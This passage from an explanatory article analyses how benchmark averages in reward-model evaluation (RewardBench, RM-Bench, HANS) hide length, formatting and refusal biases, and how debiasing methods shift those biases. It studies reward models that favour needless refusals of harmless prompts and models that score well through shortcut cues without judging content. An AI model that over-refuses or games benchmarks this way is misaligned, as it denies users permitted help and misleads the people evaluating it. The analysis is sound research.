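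Suppose 30% of the weight is on aligned pairs and q = 1. Then b = ln(0.3 / 0.7) / 2 = −0.42. Accuracy is 71.8% on aligned pairs and 92.3% on opposed pairs, for an average of 86.1%. An unbiased model with the same content sensitivity scores 84.1%, so a moderate bias in the benchmark's majority direction raises the score. Even at b = −0.9, where accuracy on aligned pairs is only 54%, the average is 84.2%, slightly above the unbiased model's.

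A model that starts at b = +0.42 scores 77.9% on the same mixture. Debiasing it to b = 0 adds 6.2 points, and overshooting to −0.42 adds another 2.0, so a developer who chose the version with the highest average would keep the one that overshot.

The optimal bias is a sensible use of a base rate. Someone who had to guess the labels from noisy evidence about content, and who knew that the shorter answer was better 70% of the time, would do best by giving length exactly this weight. But that base rate is specific to the benchmark. On a collection with the opposite mixture, the model with b = −0.42 would score 77.9%.

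The incentive is strongest for weak models, because they have the least content information to set against the base rate.

| Content sensitivity q | Unbiased average | Best b when w = 0.3 | Average at best b | Gain from the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1% | −0.85 | 74.7% | 5.6 points |
| 1 | 84.1% | −0.42 | 86.1% | 2.0 points |
| 2 | 97.7% | −0.21 | 97.9% | 0.2 points |

Equal weights don't fully solve the problem either, because the two sides may differ in difficulty. Suppose q is 2 on aligned pairs and 1 on opposed pairs, as it might be if the aligned pairs came from models far apart in ability. An unbiased model gets 97.7% and 84.1%, an average of 90.9%. A model with b = −0.5 gets 93.3% on both, which is a higher average because it loses less accuracy on the easy pairs than it gains on the hard ones. Since its two accuracies are identical, a reader who checked only for a gap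 between the sides would wrongly conclude that the model was unbiased.

### What counts as a share in RewardBench

In these formulas, w is a share of the weight, which can differ a lot from the share of the pairs. Lambert and colleagues average by prompt within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, then give all four main sections equal weight in the final score and a fifth part, made of older test sets, half as much. Chat has 358 pairs, while the six code subsets have 984 pairs and half the weight of the Reasoning section. One Chat pair therefore moves the final score 5.5 times as much as one code pair. Adding pairs to a section changes the mixture within it but does not change the section's total weight.

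Models with opposite profiles can also get similar final scores. Tülu-2-DPO-7B was far ahead on Chat and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat was ahead on Chat Hard, but their final scores were 71.7 and 69.8. The other sections contributed to that near-tie, so it doesn't come only from the Chat and Chat Hard differences cancelling out. Still, a reader couldn't infer the two profiles from the final scores.

### Refusals in the Safety section

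RewardBench's Safety section is a real example of unequal weights. Of its 740 pairs, 490 reward refusing and 250 reward complying. The 490 includes all 136 pairs from the Do Not Answer subset, where the better answer is mostly, though perhaps not always, a refusal. A rule that always prefers the refusal, whether or not the request is harmful, would score 490 / 740, or 66.2%, and one that always prefers compliance would score 33.8%.

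The scores that Lambert and colleagues published in 2024 use different subset weights. The benchmark's code swapped the sizes of the two XSTest subsets, listing 250 prompts to refuse and 154 to answer. A comment in the correction, *Update src/constants.py* by natolambert, dates the mistake to before 9 September 2024. Only the swapped counts reproduce the published averages. With those counts, always preferring the refusal would have scored 79.2% and always preferring compliance 20.8%.

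The table shows the Safety scores of four models, recalculated from their published subset accuracies. All figures are percentages, and the last column weights refusing and answering equally.

| Model | Refusing is right (490 pairs) | Answering is right (250 pairs) | Swapped counts, as published | Correct counts | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefer refusal | 100 | 0 | 79.2 | 66.2 | 50.0 |
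| Always prefer compliance | 0 | 100 | 20.8 | 33.8 | 50.0 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 77.6 | 16.8 | 66.1 | 57.0 | 47.2 |
| Matter-0.1-7B-boost | 58.4 | 96.8 | 66.3 | 71.4 | 77.6 |
| beaver-7b-v1.0-cost | 93.1 | 35.2 | 81.8 | 73.5 | 64.1 |
| zephyr-7b-alpha | 66.3 | 96.8 | 74.3 | 76.6 | 81.6 |

Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and Matter-0.1-7B-boost are nearly tied in the published scores, at 66.1 and 66.3, but are 14 points apart by the correct counts. Qwen preferred the refusal in most cases, whether or not it was right, while Matter almost never preferred a refusal when the prompt was harmless.

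Qwen scores 57.0%, nine points lower than it would by always preferring the refusal. With equal weights, its score is slightly below chance, so these pairs give no evidence that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The undocumented reference model may partly explain the low score.

The score of PKU-Alignment's beaver-7b-v1.0-cost is harder to interpret. Its published score is 81.8%, but it ranked the right answer higher on only 35.2% of the prompts it should have answered. Under the swapped counts, the always-refuse rule would have scored within three points of the model. With the correct counts, the model scores 73.5%, seven points above the rule, so it has some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but most of its score could come from favoring refusals.

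The mistake in the code also changed the order of models. Beaver led zephyr-7b-alpha by 7.5 points in the published figures but trails it by 3.1 with the correct counts. The swapped counts had raised the share of weight on refusals from 66% to 79%, which favoured Beaver because it leaned towards refusing.

Correct counts aren't a neutral standard, though, because they reflect how many prompts each source dataset happened to supply. A developer whose users rarely ask for anything dangerous might care mostly about needless refusals. If harmful requests made up 5% of the prompts, Beaver would score 38% and Zephyr 95%. A developer for whom one harmful answer is far worse than one needless refusal would want a different weighting. The choice of weighting depends on how people will use the model.

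RewardBench 2 also seems to favour refusals. In its Safety subset, Ravuru and Srivastava found that answers opening with an apology or refusal phrase are correct 78% of the time, against a base rate of about 25%. Many of those refusals are appropriate, but a model could gain points by favouring refusal wording regardless of the request.

### HANS: a test split down the middle

Research on language understanding has an older example in which the balance is exact. It comes from natural language inference, the task on which Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were using three crude rules:

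- **Lexical overlap:** assume that the premise entails any sentence built from its words. The rule wrongly accepts "The doctor paid the actor" after "The doctor was paid by the actor".
- **Subsequence:** assume that it entails any unbroken run of its words. The rule wrongly accepts "The actor danced" after "The doctor near the actor danced".
- **Constituent:** assume that it entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. The rule wrongly accepts "The artist slept" after "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

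The HANS test has 10,000 examples for each shortcut rule. For each rule, five sentence templates produced examples where the rule gives the right answer, and five produced examples where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 examples per template. A model that follows the rules always answers "entailment", so it gets every example right in one half and wrong in the other, and scores 50% overall.

The four models that McCoy and colleagues tested came close to this pattern. All had done well on the standard test of MNLI, the crowdsourced dataset used to train them. On HANS, their accuracy was nearly perfect on examples where the rules worked and mostly below 10% on examples where the rules failed.

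The MNLI training data help explain why. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. In the formula above, w = 0.89 and q = 1 give a best cue weight of +1.06. On data with the same mixture, a model with that weight would score 92.6%, compared with 84.1% for an unbiased model. On an evenly split test, the score of the model with that weight would fall to 72.9%. A test drawn from the same source as the training data therefore rewards the shortcut, while an evenly split test exposes it if the two halves are examined separately.

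Ravuru and Srivastava found the same pattern in 2026 when they trained BERT on MNLI again and measured 52.4% accuracy on HANS, averaged over three training runs. Accuracy was over 97% on the entailment half. On the non-entailment half, it was 9.5% for lexical overlap, 1.4% for subsequence and 5.3% for constituent. The overall score is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the model predicted entailment for almost all examples in both halves.

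RoBERTa's overall score of 74.5% doesn't show how much its accuracy varied between rules. On the half where the rules fail, it scored 80.5% on lexical overlap examples, 30.2% on subsequence examples and 40.7% on constituent examples. It had largely overcome the lexical overlap rule but still relied on the other two.

Averaging also hid how unstable BERT was. Its accuracy on the lexical overlap examples where the rule fails had a standard deviation of 9.8 points across the three runs. These examples make up a sixth of HANS, so the overall score varied by only 1.7 points. Models from two runs with similar overall scores could have learned noticeably different things about word order.

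Larger and newer models can have the same weakness. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that LLaMA and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI scored 39.2% and 45.1% on the half of HANS where the rules fail. Both scores are far higher than BERT's but still below 50%. The small training set may partly explain the low scores, so these results don't show how well such models can do at their best.

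Some researchers now avoid the overall figure. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a paper on removing shortcuts, reports BERT's accuracy on the non-entailment half separately, along with its lowest accuracy among the six combinations of rule and correct answer. The second figure is a form of worst-group accuracy, which a model can't raise by doing better where a shortcut already works.

### Why this isn't Simpson's paradox

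People sometimes call such misleading averages Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 article by the statistician Edward Simpson. In its usual form, one option does better than another in every subgroup but worse when the subgroups are pooled. For example, a treatment might have a higher recovery rate than another among both mild and severe cases but a lower rate overall, because doctors gave it mostly to severe cases. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) attributes the paradox to differences in how the totals are distributed across the groups, and notes that it involves no logical contradiction.

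Two reward models on the same benchmark can't produce such a reversal, because they are scored on the same pairs with the same weights. If model A is at least as accurate as model B in every subset, A's average is at least as high as B's. When the average misleads about opposed cues, one model is more accurate on aligned pairs and the other on opposed pairs, and these differences partly or fully cancel.

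*Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) lists Yule's association paradox among the relatives of Simpson's paradox. In Yule's paradox, two variables are unrelated within each subgroup but related in the pooled data. Cancellation is roughly the reverse, because the cue is related to accuracy in both subgroups, but in opposite directions, so the relation disappears in the average.

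The literature doesn't always distinguish cancellation or dilution from reversal. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) studied whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The aggregate results showed no such effect, but splitting them by context revealed significant deterioration in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, using a definition that includes relationships that disappear as well as ones that reverse. However, an effect that appears in some contexts but not in the total is closer to cancellation or dilution than to reversal.

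Simpson's paradox and cancellation call for different precautions. Using the same pairs and weights for every model rules out Simpson's paradox but does not prevent cancellation, which can be detected only from separate results for each subset.

A true reversal can still occur when scores come from different versions of a benchmark. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat was more accurate than Qwen1.5-7B-Chat both on the Safety pairs that favour refusing (86.3% to 84.5%) and on those that favour answering (41.6% to 39.2%). It also scored higher overall, by 76.3 to 74.8 with the swapped counts and by 71.2 to 69.2 with the correct counts. But anyone who compared the larger model's corrected 71.2 with the smaller model's published 74.8 would wrongly rank the smaller model higher.

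## Can the score rise because only the bias changed?

A benchmark score can rise when only the model's bias has changed. The evidence comes from experiments that change how strongly a reward model responds to a cue and measure its accuracy on aligned, matched and opposed pairs before and after. Several of these experiments raised a benchmark score with no sign that the model judged content better. In one case, a correction for length turned a preference for long answers into a preference for short ones, and the overall score barely moved.

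### Three corrections to the same two models

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares three methods that correct a reward model without retraining it. The simplest, a length penalty, subtracts 0.001 from the score for every character in the answer.

Locally weighted regression (LWR) estimates the effect of length from the scores themselves:

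1. Score a large set of answers and record the length of each.
2. At each length, fit a straight line to the scores of answers of similar length, with the most weight on the nearest ones. The fitted values form a smooth curve of the usual score at each length.
3. Subtract the usual score from the actual one, so that an answer scores high only if it beats other answers of about its own length.

The third method, CIRM, is their own, and it works on the model's neurons:

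1. Run 500 RewardBench examples through the model and measure five cues in the answers: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the words of the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type.
2. Compute the rank correlation between each neuron's activation and each cue.
3. For each cue, pick the neurons with the most positive and the most negative correlations.
4. Hold those neurons at their median activation whenever the model scores an answer.

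CIRM changed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and 0.085% of those in FsfairX, which has 7 billion. The table gives RM-Bench accuracy in percent. The last two columns are estimates of content sensitivity q and cue weight b, calculated from the Easy and Hard columns.

| Model and correction | Easy (aligned) | Normal (matched) | Hard (opposed) | Overall | q | b |
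|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, none | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 | 0.60 | +0.60 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 | 0.59 | +0.34 |
| FsfairX, LWR | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 | 0.54 | −0.30 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 | 0.60 | +0.62 |
| GRM, none | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 | 0.50 | +0.61 |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 | 0.51 | +0.48 |
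| GRM, LWR | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 | 0.47 | +0.04 |
| GRM, CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 | 0.51 | +0.57 |

For FsfairX before any correction, the position on the bell curve is Φ⁻¹(0.884) = 1.197 for Easy and Φ⁻¹(0.498) = −0.005 for Hard. The earlier formulas then give

q = (1.197 − 0.005) / 2 = 0.60

b = (1.197 + 0.005) / 2 = 0.60

After LWR the positions are 0.244 and 0.844, so

q = (0.244 + 0.844) / 2 = 0.54

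b = (0.244 − 0.844) / 2 = −0.30

FsfairX's bias was towards the longer, more formatted answer and is now towards the plainer one, at about half the strength. If only the bias b had changed and content sensitivity q had stayed at 0.60, accuracy would have been 62% on Easy and 82% on Hard. The measured figures are 60% and 80%, so the change in bias explains nearly all of the change in accuracy, though content sensitivity may also have fallen slightly.

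The design of the two length corrections supports the same conclusion. Both change a score by an amount that depends only on the answer's length, so they can't alter the ranking of two answers with the same number of characters. They can therefore affect accuracy only by changing how scores depend on length. Accuracy on Normal can still change by a point or two, because answers in the same style may not be exactly the same length.

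The estimates of q and b are rough. They treat length and Markdown as one cue of one strength, although some pairs in RM-Bench differ by one step of style and others by two. They also use accuracies averaged over chat, code, mathematics and safety, and the bias may differ between these domains. If the simple model fitted exactly, accuracy on Normal would equal Φ(q), which is 72% before LWR and 71% after. The measured values are more than three points higher. One likely reason is that style matters more in some pairs than in others, which adds noise to the Easy and Hard comparisons but not to Normal. The reversal doesn't depend on any of these assumptions, because measured accuracy was 39 points higher on Easy than on Hard before LWR and 20 points lower afterwards.

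It is unclear why LWR overshot on FsfairX and not on GRM. LWR fits one curve to answers from many prompts, and the trend across prompts may differ from the trend between two answers to the same prompt.

FsfairX got its best overall score, 73.0, when the length penalty moved b only part of the way to zero. The mean of Easy and Hard was 69.1 with b at +0.60, 71.0 at +0.34 and 69.9 at −0.30. This mean rose as the bias shrank and fell once the bias grew in the other direction, as the formula predicts when q hardly changes.

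### Where the RewardBench gain came from

On RewardBench, the same LWR correction raised FsfairX from 86.7 to 90.1. Shinoda and colleagues also report accuracy separately for pairs where the chosen answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter, but they don't state how they weighted the total. The total isn't an average of only those two accuracies, because GRM's total (88.96%) is lower than both (89.94% and 89.34%).

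The weighting can be worked out from the published percentages, because only certain whole numbers of pairs can produce them to two decimals. All the figures fit 885 pairs with the longer answer chosen, 1,210 with the shorter one chosen and 2,410 pairs in total. That leaves 315 pairs in neither subset, presumably because their answers are equally long. The total score is then the percentage of all pairs judged correctly. GRM got only 267 of the 315 pairs outside the subsets right (85%), which pulled its total below its scores on both subsets.

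| FsfairX, correct pairs | Number of pairs | No correction | Length penalty | LWR | CIRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer longer | 885 | 842 | 827 | 827 | 843 |
| Chosen answer shorter | 1,210 | 943 | 1,030 | 1,040 | 944 |
| Neither | 315 | 304 | 304 | 304 | 305 |
| Total | 2,410 | 2,089 | 2,161 | 2,171 | 2,092 |

The third row is a check on the reconstruction, because a correction based on length can't affect equally long answers. The count stays at 304 under both length corrections (and at 267 for GRM).

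LWR got 97 more pairs right where the shorter answer was correct and 15 fewer where the longer answer was correct, so the whole improvement came from the first group. RewardBench has more pairs in that group, but this imbalance isn't the main reason for the gain. The score would still have risen by 3.2 points if the two groups had equal weight.

After LWR, FsfairX was still more accurate on RewardBench's aligned pairs (93%) than on its opposed pairs (86%), while on RM-Bench the order had flipped. The RewardBench gap is weak evidence that the bias kept its original sign, because RewardBench uses different prompts for the aligned and opposed pairs, and many of its aligned pairs are easy.

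CIRM avoided the usual trade-off largely because it changed very little. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that it avoids the trade-off, since accuracy rose on both length subsets for both models. FsfairX gained one pair in each subset, and GRM gained two pairs in one subset and one in the other. On RM-Bench, CIRM lowered GRM's estimated bias slightly, from 0.61 to 0.57, and barely changed FsfairX's.

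### An average gain over 33 models

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) introduced LWR in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* and applied it to 33 reward models on RewardBench. Their headline result, an average gain of 3.11 points, came from combining LWR with the length penalty. LWR alone raised the average by 2.93 points, and the penalty alone raised it by 2.18. With LWR, individual models' scores changed by between -1 and +9 points, and five of the 33 models scored lower.

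The method assumes that quality doesn't depend on length, so any trend in scores with length must be bias. This assumption fails on RewardBench. Huang and colleagues found that always picking the shorter answer is right 60% of the time on the whole benchmark and 90% of the time on Chat Hard. Choosing by length alone would therefore beat every model in the earlier table of Chat Hard scores, where the best scored 76.8%.

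They also looked for the source of the gains in Chat Hard. The more closely a model's scores had followed length, the more LWR improved it on this section, with a rank correlation of 0.76 across models. The correlation was weaker for the whole benchmark, at 0.47. Since Chat Hard makes up a quarter of the score they used, a rise of about 12 points there would produce the average LWR gain with no change anywhere else. Some of the gain may still have come from other sections. For FsfairX, one of the models they corrected, the counts above show that the gain came from opposed pairs.

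Another of their experiments tests this almost directly. They multiplied the LWR correction by a constant, so that 1.0 removes the estimated length effect and anything higher over-corrects. At 1.0, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The average gain was highest at 1.4, where it was 3.14 points. If the benchmark rewarded only judgement of content, the gain would have been highest at about 1.0.

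| Strength of the correction | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in points | 2.31 | 2.67 | 2.93 | 3.03 | 3.14 | 3.09 |

At 1.4 the scores favour short answers. Huang and colleagues explain that the ideal correlation on RewardBench is slightly negative because the shorter answer is right 60% of the time. In the formula for unequal weights, with 40% of the weight on aligned pairs and q = 1, the best b is also negative, at ln(0.4 / 0.6) / 2 = −0.20, and its benefit over b = 0 is half a point. The measured benefit is smaller, at 0.2 points, but has the same sign and order of magnitude. It is also much smaller than the first three points of gain, so most of the average gain came from removing a bias and very little from adding the opposite one.

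The same correction for formatting, measured by the number of headers, lists and bold passages, gave an average gain of 1.86 points. Correcting for length and formatting together gave 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone, perhaps because the two cues overlap.

### Removing the features that respond to Markdown

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, aimed at formatting and edited the model's internal activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites those activations as a small number of active features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as bold type. The procedure has four steps:

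1. Have a language model write 500 answers in Markdown, each with a plain-text copy that keeps the same words.
2. Run both versions through the reward model and record how active each feature is.
3. Rank the features by how much more active they are on the Markdown version and how consistent the difference is across answers. Keep the top ten.
4. Set those ten features to zero whenever the reward model scores an answer.

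They tried this on six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. On average, accuracy on RM-Bench fell by 5.1 points on Easy and 1.0 on Normal, and rose by 7.3 on Hard. Accuracy on Normal fell in all six models, by 0.2 to 2.2 points, but the overall score rose in four. The table shows two of those four and two variations that went badly.

| Model and change | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | q | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
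| Skywork, unchanged | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 | 70.3 | 0.58 | +0.64 |
| Skywork, SteerRM | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 | 71.5 | 0.58 | +0.41 |
| Skywork, direct subtraction | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 | 52.1 | 0.04 | −0.85 |
| Tulu 3, unchanged | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 | 66.5 | 0.49 | +0.91 |
| Tulu 3, SteerRM | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 | 68.1 | 0.48 | +0.62 |
| Tulu 3, Skywork's features | 54.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 | 60.0 | 0.21 | −0.10 |

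The Skywork model comes close to this case. Its overall score rose by 1.2 points while b fell by about a third and its estimated content sensitivity stayed at 0.58. This is consistent with the interpretation of Sun and colleagues, who read the near-constant Normal score as a sign that the method removes bias and leaves the judgement of content intact, as a debiasing method should.

Direct subtraction, which doesn't use the autoencoder, takes the average difference in activations between the Markdown and plain versions and subtracts it from every answer's activations. On Skywork, this produced the highest Hard score in the table, 81.5%, even though the model was close to guessing when the styles matched. A high Hard score alone is therefore not evidence of good judgement. Applying the features found in Skywork to Tulu 3 caused a milder version of the same problem, raising the Hard score by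 28 points and lowering the Normal score by 10.

### Reweighting the training data

The corrections so far leave the training data alone. The patterning method of Wang and colleagues, whose baseline reward model appeared earlier as an example of the gap between Easy and Hard, changes the weight of each training pair and trains again:

1. Train a reward model in the usual way, here Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 preference pairs.
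2. Make many slightly altered copies of it that still fit the training data. Record how the errors on each training pair rise and fall together with the errors on Easy, Normal and Hard. This gives an estimate of how each split would respond if the pair counted for more.
3. Choose a target. The main one asks for more error on Easy and less on Normal and Hard.
4. Calculate the weight for each pair that best moves the model towards the target. Where the weight comes out negative, as it did for 5.3% of pairs, swap the chosen and rejected answers.
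5. Train a new model with these weights.

The loss on Easy was therefore part of the specification. A second target set separate goals for five categories of prompt and called for no change on Normal. The first three rows below are averages over five training runs. The last row is from a single run in which Wang and colleagues reweighted pairs by length difference alone. Its overall figure is the mean of the three splits.

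| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | q | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 0.48 | +0.67 |
| Patterning, main target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 0.40 | +0.23 |
| Patterning, target by category | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 0.49 | +0.43 |
| Length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 61.7 | 0.24 | −0.34 |

With the main target, the score rose 14.2 points on Hard and fell 14.0 on Easy, which nearly cancelled. Normal fell by 1.5 points and the overall score by 0.4. The target by category gained less on Hard and left more of the bias in place, but it did better on Easy, on Normal and overall. Its gain of 0.6 points on Normal is about one standard error, so its overall gain of 1.7 points again comes mostly from a smaller bias.

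The average over categories hides large differences between them. On chat prompts, with the main target, Easy fell from 90.5% to 65.5% and Hard rose from 29.9% to 65.9%. By the formula, b went from +0.92 to zero and q stayed at about 0.4. On harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, where the right answer is usually long and the wrong one is a short refusal, Easy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% and Hard rose from 74.9% to 89.1%. The bias reversed, and Normal also dropped by 17 points. On code, almost nothing changed, and the model was near chance on matched pairs both before and after.

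The chat figures also show a limit of b. If the model now ignored style on chat prompts, its accuracy should be about the same on all three splits. Easy and Hard do have similar accuracy, but Normal is almost nine points higher, at 74.3%. Style must still be affecting the scores, helping the plainer answer in some pairs and the more elaborate one in others. A b of zero means only that these effects cancel on average.

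Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage on harmless prompts to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and swapped the labels of more than a quarter of them. When they reset the weights to 1, the drop on Easy for harmless prompts shrank from 44 points to 13. Across RM-Bench, Normal returned to its original level and Hard remained 14.6 points above its original level. That version comes closest to a change in bias alone, because b fell from 0.67 to 0.28 while q fell only from 0.48 to 0.45.

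RewardBench 2 is only a partly independent check, because Wang and colleagues consulted it when choosing their settings. Accuracy there fell by 1.4 points with the main target, by 4.3 with the target by category and by 9.4 with the length-only weights. Long answers tend to be wrong on that benchmark, so a weaker preference for length should help. The falls therefore suggest that retraining reduced some ability that RM-Bench doesn't measure. The target by category gave the best overall RM-Bench score, but its fall on RewardBench 2 was three times as large as the main target's.

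### When less bias is an improvement in itself

One can argue that a reward model has improved if it stops preferring a wrong answer because of its headings, even if it is no better at spotting errors. The earlier arithmetic supports this for an even mix of aligned and opposed pairs, where the less biased model chooses the correct answer more often.

How far the reply applies depends on the pairs the model will be used on. Each correction in the table below lowered accuracy on Easy and raised it on Hard, so the two effects cancel at some share of aligned pairs. For FsfairX with LWR, accuracy fell 28.8 points on Easy and rose 30.3 on Hard, so the effects cancel when aligned pairs make up 30.3 / (28.8 + 30.3) = 51% of the unmatched pairs. The correction helps if the share is lower and hurts if it is higher.

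| Correction | Lost on Easy | Gained on Hard | Balance at this share of aligned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty, FsfairX | 6.0 | 9.7 | 62% |
| LWR, FsfairX | 28.8 | 30.3 | 51% |
| LWR, GRM | 17.2 | 21.3 | 55% |
| SteerRM, Skywork | 5.0 | 9.2 | 65% |
| Patterning, main target | 14.0 | 14.2 | 50% |
| Patterning, target by category | 5.6 | 10.2 | 65% |

The gentle corrections are safer because they lose little on Easy relative to what they gain on Hard. They raise the score even when the longer answer is right in six cases out of ten, which is roughly the share in the public preference datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined. At that share, LWR would lower FsfairX's score by about 5 points, while the length penalty would still raise it by a fraction of a point. Whether the 5-point drop is a real loss depends on whether people in those datasets chose longer answers because they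 were better or merely because they were longer.

So the reply holds if the cue has no value of its own, if b moves towards zero without going far past it, and if opposed pairs are common enough in practice. The length penalty on FsfairX meets the last two conditions. LWR on FsfairX is a doubtful case. It halves the size of the bias, but someone who uses the model to rank detailed explanations against curt ones now has a different problem.

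A real reduction in bias can also leave the average unchanged. Fein and colleagues corrected the length bias of an older DeBERTa-based reward model, and the correlation between its scores and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, averaged over the models they corrected, did not fall significantly. A developer who judged such a correction by the average alone might discard it as useless.

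### Changes that raised accuracy on matched pairs too

If a model has become better at judging content, its accuracy should rise on pairs where the cue is equal. The length penalty raised FsfairX's score on Normal by 1.4 points, but the penalty can't reorder equally long answers, so that gain must come from differences in length between answers of the same style.

A training method called DIR is a better candidate. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, add a small classifier during training that predicts from the reward model's internal activations which answer has more of the cue. The better the classifier predicts, the larger the reward model's penalty, so the reward model learns to carry less information about the cue. To test formatting, they planted a bias by adding pairs to clean data. In each added pair,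 a version of an answer with bold text or a list was labeled better than the same answer without it. They then compared ordinary training with three remedies, including Zhang and colleagues' format method. The table gives percentages, with the mean of the four RewardBench sections in the last row.

| | Ordinary training | Planted pairs removed | Zhang's method | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold version wins | 89.0 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 51.2 |
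| List version wins | 92.5 | 52.5 | 53.0 | 52.0 |
| Chat | 98.3 | 92.2 | 97.2 | 93.0 |
| Chat Hard | 71.4 | 64.4 | 72.8 | 80.1 |
| Safety | 83.1 | 75.5 | 82.9 | 89.6 |
| Reasoning | 85.1 | 81.4 | 89.7 | 92.2 |
| Mean | 84.5 | 78.4 | 85.7 | 88.7 |

DIR lost 5 points on Chat and gained 9 on Chat Hard, which is the usual trade-off between those sections. But it also gained 7 points on Reasoning, where most pairs are near-identical programs that formatting can't distinguish. The mean scores of the three remedies also differ by ten points, though all three brought the two biases close to the ideal 50%, so the measured bias can't explain the difference.

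DIR's lead could come from better judgement, but it could also come from variation between training runs. Oddly, removing about 2% of the training pairs, all mislabelled, lowered the score in every section by 4 to 8 points. If that drop is partly due to chance, some of DIR's gain may be too.

The clearest rise on matched pairs came from more and better training data. Wang and colleagues reproduce RM-Bench scores for Skywork-Reward-V2, a later series whose developers selected 26 million preference pairs from 40 million. The first row shows the older Skywork model from the SteerRM experiment.

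| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | q | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 | 0.58 | +0.64 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 0.71 | +0.59 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 0.96 | +0.44 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 1.49 | +0.39 |
| The same, trained on all 40 million pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 1.75 | +0.23 |

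All three splits rise together, which a change in b alone could not cause. From the Llama model trained on the older data to the one trained on the curated data, Normal rose by 20 points and q more than doubled. The bias also shrank, but at b = +0.39 it is still about as large as the bias that remained in FsfairX after the length penalty, where Hard was only 60%. The newer model gets 86.5% on Hard mainly because the content now outweighs the cue.

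## Can a model pass both sides without judging content?

A model can do well on both sides without judging content if it can tell from the prompt which side a pair comes from. It can then favour long answers to some prompts and short answers to others. A model that always favours long answers can't do well on both sides, because the subsets reward opposite shortcuts.

### A length rule that depends on the prompt

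Suppose a benchmark has 500 open questions and 500 trick questions, each with a pair of answers to compare. For open questions, such as how to prepare for a job interview, the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs. For trick questions, the tempting wrong answer tends to be long and polished, so the shorter answer is better in 80% of pairs. A reward model classifies the type of question correctly 90% of the time. It favours the longer answer when it classifies a question as open and the shorter answer when it classifies a question as a trick.

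The model is right if it recognises the question type and the cue for that type works (0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of pairs). It is also right if it mistakes the type and the cue for the correct type would have misled it (0.1 × 0.2 = 2%). It therefore scores 74% on both subsets without judging content. A model that always favoured the longer answer would score 80% on open questions and 20% on trick questions.

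In general, let t be the share of prompts whose type the model recognises, and a the share of pairs in which the cue points the right way for that type. If mistakes about the type are unrelated to whether the cue works, then

accuracy = t × a + (1 − t) × (1 − a) = 0.5 + 2 × (t − 0.5) × (a − 0.5)

The table shows how many pairs the model gets right in each part of the invented benchmark.

| | Longer answer better | Shorter answer better | Accuracy |
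|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 360 of 400 | 10 of 100 | 74% |
| Trick questions | 10 of 100 | 360 of 400 | 74% |
| All questions | 370 of 500 (74%) | 370 of 500 (74%) | 74% |

Every total is 74%, so splitting the results by subset or into aligned and opposed pairs doesn't reveal the rule. It is visible only in the four inner cells, where accuracy is either 90% or 10%. The earlier formulas for content sensitivity and cue weight would give q = 0.64 and b = 0, the values expected from an unbiased model with some ability to judge content. These estimates are misleading because the formulas assume one cue weight for all prompts.

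A reward model can represent such a rule easily, because it reads the prompt along with the answer. Suppose its score is

score = c(prompt) + b(prompt) × length

The term c(prompt) is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels out of the difference between their scores. The cue weight b(prompt) doesn't cancel, and it can be positive for one type of prompt and negative for another.

On RewardBench, this rule would be easiest to use for the conflict between Chat and PRM Math, because a competition maths problem looks nothing like a request for a recipe. Chat and Chat Hard are harder to tell apart, since both contain ordinary requests.

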